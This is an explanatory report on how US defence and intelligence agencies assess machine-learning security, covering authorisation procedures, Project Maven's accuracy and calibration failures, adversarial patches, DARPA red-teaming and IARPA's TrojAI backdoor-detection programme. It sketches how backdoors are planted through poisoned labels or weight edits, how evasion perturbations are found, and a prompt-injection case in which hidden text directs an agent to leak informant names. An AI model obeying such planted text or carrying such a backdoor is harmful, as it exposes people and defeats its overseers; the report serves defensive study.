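# The security of machine learning in defence and intelligence agencies: how the risks are assessed, and by whom

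## How an agency decides whether a machine-learning system may be used

Defence and intelligence agencies use machine learning, software that draws its rules from examples, to pick out vehicles in satellite images, sort intelligence reports, write computer code and answer staff questions through chatbots. Each use can fail or be attacked in ways that ordinary computer security was not designed to find. Before such a system runs on a military or intelligence network, somebody has to work out how it could go wrong, what an enemy could do to it, and whether its usefulness outweighs the remaining risk. In the United States, a named person called the authorising official makes that judgment and accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. By signing, the official grants the system an authority to operate (ATO), which is formal permission to run on a network, often for a limited time or with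 conditions.

Most of the public record on these decisions is American. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, publishes its procedures and some of its findings. Agencies classify much of the rest, so outsiders can study the rules more closely than they can study how officials apply them.

### Training, weights and use

A programmer who wants an alarm to sound when an aircraft drops below 500 feet writes a line of code for it, and a reviewer can find that line, check the figure and correct it. A machine-learning model has no such line. To build one that recognises tanks, engineers gather thousands of photographs that people have labelled, and start with a large set of numbers, the model weights, at more or less random values. The model uses the weights to calculate a guess for each photograph. A training program measures the error and adjusts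 the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The engineers repeat this many times until the guesses are good.

Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average error, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), where xᵢ is one of n photographs, yᵢ is its correct label and f(xᵢ; w) is the model's guess. This error depends only on how close the guesses are to the labels, not on what the guesses are based on. If most of the tanks in the collection stood on sand, weights that react to sand may reduce the error about as much as weights that react to tanks. The language models behind chatbots are first trained the same way, with the next fragment of text as the label.

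Once training ends, the agency feeds the model new images or text and acts on the output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks during training from attacks during use. An attacker needs some control over the data, code or weights during training, but during use may only need to be able to send the model an input. The two stages overlap when a model keeps learning while in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it so thoroughly in less than 24 hours that Microsoft took it down.

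A large language model has billions of weights, and no single weight holds a rule that a reviewer could delete. Researchers can trace some of the activity inside a model, but they cannot use this to predict everything it will do. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptographic methods, and that some mathematical results limit how well common defences can ever work. Engineers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them. An agency therefore relies heavily on tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

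### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

Security staff have long described what they protect as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the information or with the system's behaviour. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. If a model searches images for missile launchers, an enemy could breach its confidentiality by finding out which sites it covers, its integrity by getting it to label a launcher as a lorry, and its availability by flooding it with so many images that the results arrive a day late.

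The National Security Agency (NSA), best known for intercepting foreign communications, also helps to protect national security systems: government computer systems that handle classified information or support military or intelligence work. Staff in its unit for AI describe their task, on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page, as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The phrase fits four families of attack in the NIST classification fairly well:

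- Poisoning makes a model learn the wrong thing: an attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, sometimes to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Evasion makes a finished model do the wrong thing: an attacker changes an input, or an object in the world, so that the model misreads it.
- Misuse also belongs under doing: an attacker gets round the limits on a generative model, one that produces text or images, and obtains output that its developer meant to prevent.
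- Privacy attacks make a system reveal the wrong thing: an attacker draws out its training data, its weights or the private files within its reach.

The families overlap, because evasion and poisoning are techniques while privacy and misuse describe the attacker's goals. An attacker might poison a model to make it leak, for example. Prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that a language model treats as an instruction from its user, can serve almost any goal. The labels have also changed. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, an article on an earlier edition of the classification, lists the fourth family as "abuse", meaning the use of planted instructions to turn a system to an attacker's own ends. "Privacy" covers much that a security officer would call confidentiality, including theft of the model's weights.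 That theft is often a step towards another attack, since someone with a copy of the model can practise evasion attacks on it undisturbed.

The three verbs in the NSA's slogan don't cover attacks that slow a system down. An attacker can send a model inputs that take unusual amounts of computing to process, which delays everyone else's answers. The model has learned nothing false and revealed nothing, and its answers may all be correct. The NSA does name availability among the things its unit protects, so only the slogan omits this harm, but a team that used the slogan as a checklist would miss it.

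Many failures of machine-learning systems involve no attacker. If a tank crew drapes a patterned sheet over its vehicle to make an imagery model report a lorry, that is a security failure, because someone caused it on purpose. If the same model misses an undisguised tank in snow because it was trained on desert photographs, that is a reliability failure, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such ordinary inaccuracy outside their classification. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. For the tank model, it might consist of trials in sand and snow, with and without sheets, the error rates from each, and an argument that those rates are good enough for directing an analyst to possible tanks. The same evidence and argument might fall well short of justifying the use of the model to aim a weapon.

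### From first description to signature

The US Department of Defense's working manual for these decisions is the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts the department's general procedure, the Risk Management Framework, to AI. Much of the guide is advice, and each organisation within the department sets its own tolerance for risk, but all of them must have an authorisation before a system begins operating.

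The system owner, the person or office responsible for the system, first categorises it by listing the kinds of information it will handle and judging how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm the mission. A tool that summarises public news might rate low on all three, while one that sorts intercepted messages would rate high on confidentiality at least. The owner must also consider aggregation, since a model that combines many harmless records may produce something secret.

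The category determines the initial list of safeguards, which the security staff then adapt. Typical safeguards are limits on who can reach the training data, logs of who changed what, checks that nobody has altered a model file, and records of where the data came from. To help teams choose, the Department of Defense matches threats at each stage of a system's life to safeguards, drawing on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. A team may not skip steps, but it may depart from the list if it records the departure in the system's security plan, where the authorising official will see it.

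Testing comes next. Staff scan the servers and programs around the model, repair any serious flaws, and then test the model again, because the repairs can change how it performs. The model also goes through its own security assessment, with records of its source, training and test results. Vulnerability scans look for known weaknesses in code and settings, so they do not detect behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model's weights. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, calls for periodic tests by independent government teams even where automated checks already run. It also requires machine-readable evidence about a program's components, construction and security before the program can run on the department's networks.

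The team records any weakness it cannot repair in a plan of action and milestones, a running list of open weaknesses and the work needed to close them. The whole file, including the remaining risks, goes through an assessor to the authorising official, who can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. A decision to run a system despite a serious unrepaired flaw needs a written justification. There is no pass mark, and the Department of Defense concedes that "there is currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reasonably reach different decisions on similar files.

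Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, though performance figures should inform their decisions. The security procedure alone would therefore not necessarily stop the use of a model that is secure but performs badly. The 2026 instruction makes the organisation that fields the system responsible for its performance. For each use of AI, the Department of War requires that organisation to identify the risks, set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and keep checking while it runs.

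After approval, staff monitor the system. They look for results that drift from the behaviour the model showed after training, junk data meant to sway its output, and queries meant to drive up the cost of monitoring. The security team reviews the safeguards at least once a year. An official may allow a system to run unmonitored in some circumstances, but must document the reasons.

The Pentagon has announced a replacement for the underlying Risk Management Framework. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) criticised the old procedure for relying on "static checklists" and manual work, and set out five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) with automated checks throughout in place of "snapshot in time" assessments. However, the Department of War's *Library*, the chief information officer's list of policies, still included the old framework's instruction in mid-2026,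 and the September 2026 instruction still refers software teams to the AI guide. For now, people who bring a model to an authorising official are working with both the old and new arrangements.

### Who can stop a system

Formally, the power to refuse or withdraw permission sits with the authorising official. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, includes the question of who that official is in its self-assessment for project teams, which is sensible, since a project that cannot name one has nobody to say no. Other people can stop things at narrower points:

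- The system owner can decline to field the system, take it offline or cut it off from a source of data.
- The security manager, who looks after the system's protection from day to day, can send an application back for missing evidence and hold up a new connection or model until somebody has assessed it.
- Testers check that the system meets its specification and does what its users need. They have no veto, but a bad result can leave the official without grounds for signing.
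- A red team attacks the system with its owner's permission. It can turn a theoretical weakness into a working demonstration, which somebody must then either repair or accept in writing.
- The counterintelligence officer looks at the people and companies behind the system. A warning that a foreign intelligence service has a hold on a supplier can end a purchase before there is anything to test.

Testers have gained some influence over authorisation. ExecutiveGov reports that under newer Pentagon guidance, cyber test results inform both authorisation decisions and the interim authority to test that can come before them.

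Orders can also come from outside the organisation. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 June, re-established a committee of senior officials that sets baseline security requirements for these systems. NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The memorandum also allows the NSA director to issue an emergency directive when a system faces a substantial threat. The director can use it to order the agency concerned to take any lawful action needed to protect the system, even if the agency's own authorising official had accepted the risk.

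### One model in two offices

The procedure ties permission to both a system and its use because the risk of an attack depends on both. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) assess that risk by combining the attack's likelihood, the system's exposure and the impact. They observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. An agent is a language model with tools and permission to take a series of actions by itself.

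An agency might use the same language model in two offices. In the first, it summarises public news, has no access to secret information, and can only put text on an analyst's screen. In the second, it works as an agent that can search classified files and send messages. An attacker could hide a sentence in a document telling any AI system that reads it to find the names of informants and send them to a certain address. In the first office, the model has no access to such names and no way to send them, so the likely damage is a garbled summary. In the second, the result could be spillage, meaning that information reaches a system or person not cleared to hold it.

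Hostile text can get into the second office. An intelligence archive is full of captured papers, intercepted emails and foreign reports, and adversaries wrote many of them.

The table scores both offices from 1 (little concern) to 5 (serious concern). The scores are rough judgments about an invented case, and an official comparing real systems would want test results to support each score.

| Factor | News summaries | Classified search and messages |
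|---|---|---|
| Exposure: how much text from outsiders reaches the model | 5: any web page may carry hostile text | 3: mostly internal files, with some captured or intercepted material |
| Attacker feasibility: how easily an attacker could deliver the text | 4: anybody can publish a page | 2: the agency must collect the document and a search must then retrieve it |
| Impact: the worst plausible result | 1: a misleading summary of public facts | 5: exposure of informants |
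| Defences: how weak they are | 1: no secrets or tools within reach | 4: one account reads widely and sends without approval |
| Observability: how hard an attack is to notice | 2: the analyst can open the original article | 4: a harmful message may look like routine traffic |
| Total | 13 | 18 |

The news office is easier to attack, as its exposure and feasibility scores show, but it is rated safer overall because a successful attack there achieves little. If the agency now limited the agent's searches to files the user is already allowed to read, and held every message until the user approved it, the scores for defences and observability might improve to 2 each. That would bring the total down to 14 with the weights unchanged.

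Adding up the scores also has a weakness. The new total is only one point worse than the news office's, yet the worst result is still the exposure of informants. A sensible official would look at impact separately and ask whether a low score elsewhere compensates for it.

The model itself still matters, because a backdoor in its weights would be present in both offices, as would any general tendency to follow planted instructions. But a better model cannot make up for carelessly set permissions around it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of defences that stop a model from memorising its training data, which do not stop a search tool from returning documents that users should not see.

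Under the Pentagon's procedure, the system that hosts a model needs an authorization to operate, but the model does not need a separate one. Evidence about the model goes into the host system's file. A second office can reuse that evidence instead of repeating the tests, but its officials must check that it meets the security needs of the new use.

Gradual change is harder to catch. Adding a model to an approved system does not typically require a new authorisation, although a change in the level of risk should. The Department of Defense recommends that owners reconsider a system's category at least at each re-authorisation, and leaves the decision to the authorising official. If the news office connects its summariser to the staff mailbox between two reviews, the model can read private correspondence and perhaps send it. The official will hear of this only if somebody recognises the new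 connection as a change in risk.

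## Project Maven: image recognition outside the conditions it was trained for

A model can become riskier, even if nobody alters it or connects it to anything new, when people use it somewhere its developers never tested it. Project Maven is a well-documented example. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, when American drones over Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia were filming far more than analysts could watch. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project until late 2021, wanted software to search the video first and mark anything a person should look at.

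The first models went to special operations troops in Somalia at the end of 2017. The troops found them useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. The models later improved enough to be of some help. During one raid they detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, although more than half of their detections were still wrong. Google, an early supplier, chose not to renew its contract after staff protests. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the map-based software that became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing that software for targeting in 2020, and by May 2022 was using it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in a day.

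The name Maven now covers both the recognition models, which search images for possible targets, and the Smart System, which displays the results as yellow boxes alongside maps, radar and intelligence reports. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user can select a detected target, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike in the same program. A wrong label, which in 2017 wasted some of an analyst's time, can now be the first step towards an attack.

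The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026). Another official credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. These figures do not show how often Maven's yellow boxes are correct. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained a March memo in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a programme of record, which brings stable funding. The Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October (Vincent, 2026), and NATO has had its own version since 2025.

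### From pixels to a yellow box

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. The first layer of a typical model slides small grids of weights across the image, multiplying the weights by the numbers beneath them and adding the results at each position. One grid of weights might produce a large number wherever dark meets light, and another wherever a line runs diagonally. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as a long barrel above a row of wheels.

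The detector then considers many candidate boxes and calculates a raw score z for every label it has. A common formula, called softmax, turns the raw scores into fractions that add up to 1:

p(tank) = exp(z_tank) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all the labels k.

Suppose the raw scores for one box are 4 for "tank", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "background". The formula gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so the program labels the box a tank with a confidence of 0.90. It drops duplicate boxes and displays the remaining ones whose confidence is above a threshold that engineers or operators have set. With a lower threshold, users find more of the real tanks but also get more false alarms.

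The formula only divides a total of 1 among the available labels. If the training images contained no tractors, the system still has to put a tractor under one of the existing labels, and the tractor's score for "tank" may be high. Only tests can establish whether a score of 0.90 reflects how likely the label is to be correct.

### Jungle, snow and sea spray

Training reduces a model's average error on one collection of images. That collection is drawn from a distribution, meaning a particular mix of images and correct labels. In the field, the model's error depends on a different distribution. This difference is called distribution shift, and it means that good results on test images from the training distribution may be a very poor guide to performance in the field.

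Maven's developers trained its early models mainly on video from the Middle East. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

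In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how Maven's staff responded by collecting more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and asking suppliers to retrain the models, in some cases overnight. The scores began to recover. But the fix depended on having hundreds of enemy vehicles to photograph, so it came after the invasion had started. Manson points out that the opening days of a war are when commanders most want the speed that AI is supposed to provide.

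More data does not always solve the problem. Since 2023 the military has gathered many images of Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera. In March 2026 she said that target recognition on board the drones had not been successful, partly because the software was late and hard to fit to so many types of drone.

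Press reports often reduce Maven's accuracy to one comparison. Nordot, a news site retelling a 2024 Bloomberg report, says that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven's models about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The snow figure fits Manson's later account of Ukraine. The comparison with soldiers is harder to interpret, since Nordot does not give the number of images or say whether the soldiers and the software worked from the same ones. It is also unclear whether 60 per cent is the share of real tanks that the models found or the share of their "tank" labels that were right. A model that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent on the first measure but might score very low on the second. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no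 baseline for human performance. The 84 and 60 per cent figures are therefore best read as a rough indication from one period.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that well after the US military began using Maven in Ukraine, the software still produced ten false detections per square kilometre searched. The figure is second-hand, and the review does not give the date or the terrain. Still, a planner can do more with a rate like this than with a percentage. At ten per square kilometre, a search of 500 square kilometres would give analysts about 5,000 false detections to dismiss.

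### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

A US Air Force test shows why the confidence score also needs checking. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2021). An experimental target-recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but put its own accuracy at 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

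These are a general's spoken estimates, and the article does not say how many images the testers used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the drop.

A model is calibrated if its scores match its success rate: P(correct | score = s) = s. Of 100 detections scored at 0.9, about 90 should be right. If Simpson's 90 per cent was a typical score, only about 25 out of 100 were right, a gap of 65 percentage points. Testers measure calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct.

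The gap matters because people use the score to decide what to look at. If an agency had set its display threshold at 0.8 based on the oblique images, many of the wrong detections in overhead images would have been displayed. An analyst who trusted the score would also have had no warning that the program was working outside the conditions it was trained for.

One common fix is to divide all the raw scores by a constant T before applying the softmax formula, with T chosen so that the resulting scores match the model's accuracy on labelled test images. With T = 2.5, the score for the tank in the earlier example drops from 0.90 to 0.62. The label is still "tank", and the model is no better at finding tanks, but users get a more realistic idea of how far to rely on it. A value of T that is right for oblique images may be quite wrong for overhead ones, so this fix also requires data from the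 new conditions.

### Changing the image on purpose

Snow and camera angles defeat a detector by accident. An enemy can also look for changes that defeat it, which is an evasion attack. In the standard laboratory version, the attacker starts with an image x that the model f labels correctly and looks for a small change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the altered image its original label. For instance, it might allow no pixel to change by more than a few brightness levels. The altered image x + d is called an adversarial example.

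With a copy of the model, an attacker can find d by adapting the training procedure. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a fixed image. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up across so many pixels. A simplified model might score "tank" by adding up a million pixel values, each multiplied by a weight with an average size of 0.00001. If the attacker shifts every pixel by one brightness level in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10, compared with the tank's lead of 2.5 over the lorry in the earlier example.

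A tank crew, however, can change only the tank and its surroundings, not the pixels in an enemy's satellite image. Whatever it paints or attaches has to work from different distances and angles, in sun and cloud, and through haze or a blurred lens. Printers and paint cannot reproduce every colour in the design. The attacker may have no copy of the model to test against, and a pattern that works on an ordinary camera may fail on a thermal one. Designers of physical attacks therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. They usually limit its area instead of trying to make it invisible, so the result is a conspicuous printed patch.

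Camouflage and decoys are much older answers to the same problem. A net hides a vehicle from both people and software, and an inflatable tank may fool both. Neither requires knowledge of the model's weights. An adversarial patch may work only on the software, so a person looking at the image would still see a tank with an unusual sheet on it. For an army without access to the enemy's model, nets and inflatables are probably the safer investment. If the army knows where the model's training images came from, another cheap option is to operate in conditions that those images did not cover.

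In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began a multi-year programme on defences called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its researchers released software for testing defences against known attacks, along with more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to make common civilian detectors report objects that were not there. The researchers found it hard to keep a patch working as distance, light and angle varied, but some patches succeeded, occasionally even against models they were not designed for. Checks for unusual regions in an image could flag the patches. These results suggest that physical attacks are possible but unreliable, at least against civilian models and with patches of that generation.

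Most earlier demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). DARPA's web page for the follow-up programme, *SABER*, says that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that military systems are secure, since few people have had the means to try.

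SABER, which DARPA presented to bidders in March 2025, is meant to build a red team that can attack autonomous vehicles and aircraft of the kinds the military could field within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian describes a schedule of about two years: the team plans for four months, runs exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles for nine months, and then repeats the work with drones. Bastian argues that earlier research focused too much on the model, when an attacker could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that BAE Systems will contribute physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques.

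The choice of vehicles makes the tests harder for the attackers and more realistic. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors and describes plans to vary how much the attackers know about the system. This variation should help show whether a patch designed with full access to a model is a realistic threat from an enemy without that access. DARPA's public descriptions cover the plan but give no success rates, so officials can't yet use SABER to quantify the risk of evasion.

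### Does a human check fix it?

The usual reply to these concerns is that a person checks every target before anyone fires. This is a serious reply, since a trained analyst would probably notice a tank under a patterned sheet, or a rock with a yellow box around it. People also make deadly mistakes without AI. Lawfare lists a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there on misidentified individuals that killed ten civilians. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the 2021 strike.

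Human review covers only what the model has marked, so it can reduce false alarms but does very little about misses. If a detector misses a missile launcher, there is no yellow box to review, and the analyst may never look at that part of the image.

How well human review guards against false alarms depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose reviewers reject nine out of ten wrong detections and keep all the right ones. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 detections they approve 900 real targets and 10 mistakes, so about 1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. If the model is right 25 per cent of the time, the same reviewers approve 250 real targets and 75 mistakes, so about 23 per cent are wrong.

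Human reviewers may become less careful as the volume rises. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than two thousand. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. CSIS is more favourable, saying that the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Neither reports how often reviewers reject wrong detections at their current speed, which would settle the question.

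There is some evidence that people defer to machines under pressure. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one person's recollection, and the algorithm may have been right each time. The outcome was clearer in a case from the 2003 Iraq war, when an American crew followed the recommendation of its Patriot air-defence system and shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to Brookings, a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the rules for firing and the fact that the Tornado was not broadcasting its identity.

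In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far 9,000 adults in nine countries deferred to AI in a military identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results can't predict error rates in a targeting cell, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave operators too trusting.

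Operators can also trust a system too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. A calibrated score would help with both problems, since it would give operators a reason to accept some detections quickly and spend longer on others.

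Reviewers also need information independent of the system they are checking. In March 2026 an apparent American strike on an elementary school in Iran killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, according to Lawfare. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, connects the strike to failures in ageing target databases and a missed note that the site was a school. It also cites warnings that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. The account shows how a human check can fail when the records behind it are out of date or nobody reads them, though nothing in it points to a fault in image recognition.

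### What to ask for before using a detector

Under the Pentagon's rules the organisation that fields a system answers for its performance, so its staff should be the ones to request the evidence, and they should share it with the authorising official. A single accuracy figure is not enough. They should ask for:

- **Test data from the place of use.** The images should come from the sensors, terrain and season in which the unit will operate, and developers should not have used them for training. If no such images exist, the approval should say so and limit what users may do with a detection.
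- **Error rates by condition.** Missed targets and false alarms need separate figures, with the number of images behind each, for snow, forest, night, steep angles, damaged vehicles, and camouflage or decoys. An overall average of 80 per cent could conceal 30 per cent in snow.
- **Calibration in the same conditions.** For each band of scores, testers should report the share of detections that were right. They should also slip known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers accept, which would measure the human check instead of assuming that it works.
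- **A plan for retesting after each update.** Retraining a model on Ukrainian snow can make it worse in the desert, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. The plan should name who can withdraw an update and how quickly users can return to the previous version. Teams will need to protect time for this, given a January 2026 order to adopt AI faster.

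## TrojAI: the search for hidden backdoors in delivered models

Good test images can reveal that a detector fails in snow, but they are much less likely to reveal that somebody has trained it to fail on a signal, because the testers would have to include that signal by chance. An agency that buys a model is badly placed to rule this out, because it typically receives a file of weights and some test results. It may never see the training data or learn who labelled them, and the supplier may have started from a model downloaded from a public website. Records of a model's origin help if they exist and are accurate.

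The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies, set up a programme called TrojAI to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. Work began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover repairing models that contain backdoors. The main contractors were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST and three other laboratories tested the contractors' methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes partial success at detection and much less at repair.

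### How a patch becomes a trigger

IARPA's *TrojAI* web page gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by whether they wear combat fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the trigger, and the attacker's troops can put it on when they want to go unnoticed.

Suppose the supplier has 10,000 correctly labelled photographs, and the attacker slips in 100 more of soldiers wearing the patch, all labelled "civilian". Training now looks for weights w that minimise

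(1/10,100) × [Σ loss on the 10,000 clean photographs + Σ loss on the 100 poisoned ones].

The training program treats every label as correct. A model with enough weights can fit both the clean and the poisoned photographs by treating fatigues as evidence of a soldier unless the patch is present. If it ignored the patch, its answers would not match the labels on the 100 poisoned photographs, so each round of adjustment pushes it towards the attacker's exception.

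An ordinary accuracy test measures only the first sum. If the agency tests the classifier on 2,000 new photographs and nobody in them wears the patch, the backdoored model may score 96 per cent, the same as a model without a backdoor. Even if two of the photographs showed the patch, the errors would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. This is why IARPA says a trigger must be rare in normal use.

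Some triggers are combinations, such as a particular mark on a particular object. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, programme manager Kristopher Reese describes a yellow sticky note that makes a model read a stop sign as a yield sign, but probably has no effect on a yield sign. A tester who tried the note only on the wrong sign would not find the backdoor.

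An attacker who can edit a model's weights can write in a backdoor directly, without false labels or access to the training data. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers did this to language models using 15 clean and 15 altered examples, often with success rates near 100 per cent.

### Building 19,264 test models

To measure how well a detector works, testers need to know in advance which models have a backdoor (also called a trojan). They trained 19,264 models during TrojAI, about half of them with backdoors.

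| Type of model | Number | Example of a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 6,882 | A phrase changes the answer |
| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured shape turns one traffic sign into another |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Chosen features make malicious software look harmless |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 1,912 | A pattern sends the agent into lava instead of to its goal |
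| Object detection | 918 | A patch makes an object's box disappear |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the answer drift into an advertisement |

For the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a small polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels on those pictures. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour. Others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter, which made them harder to find for detectors designed to look for a compact patch.

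Each round of the programme had its own collection of models. Contractors received some models labelled as clean or backdoored, used them to develop a detector, and sent the detector to NIST. NIST ran it without an internet connection on models the contractors had not seen. Nobody could inspect these hidden models by hand, so the scores measured the detector itself. In later rounds the testers released fewer practice models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples of an attacker's work.

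Badly trained models caused false alarms, because a model that often confuses two signs looks much like one that somebody has trained to confuse them. The testers tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool with ordinary evasion attacks, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout.

### Scoring a detector

For each hidden model a detector gave a probability p that it contained a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these answers by cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one:

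CE = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

A lower loss is better. If a detector gives a backdoored model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor and a clean model 0.2, its loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8)/2, or about 0.16. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69. A single confident mistake can raise the loss sharply, since a clean model scored at 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum and one scored at exactly 1 makes the loss infinite. Contractors soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection.

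The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector can do better than guessing on this measure and much worse on cross-entropy loss. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy loss of 6.19, about nine times the loss from answering 0.5 every time.

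ROC-AUC was a sensible choice for comparing research methods, but an agency cannot work out from it what score should count as a warning, or how many clean models it would reject at that score.

### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model. The agency needs the weights and, for most versions of the method, a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. The procedure has four steps:

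1. For each layer of every known model, calculate features such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and measures of the layer's overall structure.
2. Train a classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these features.
3. Calculate the same features for the delivered model.
4. Use the classifier to turn them into a probability that the model contains a backdoor.

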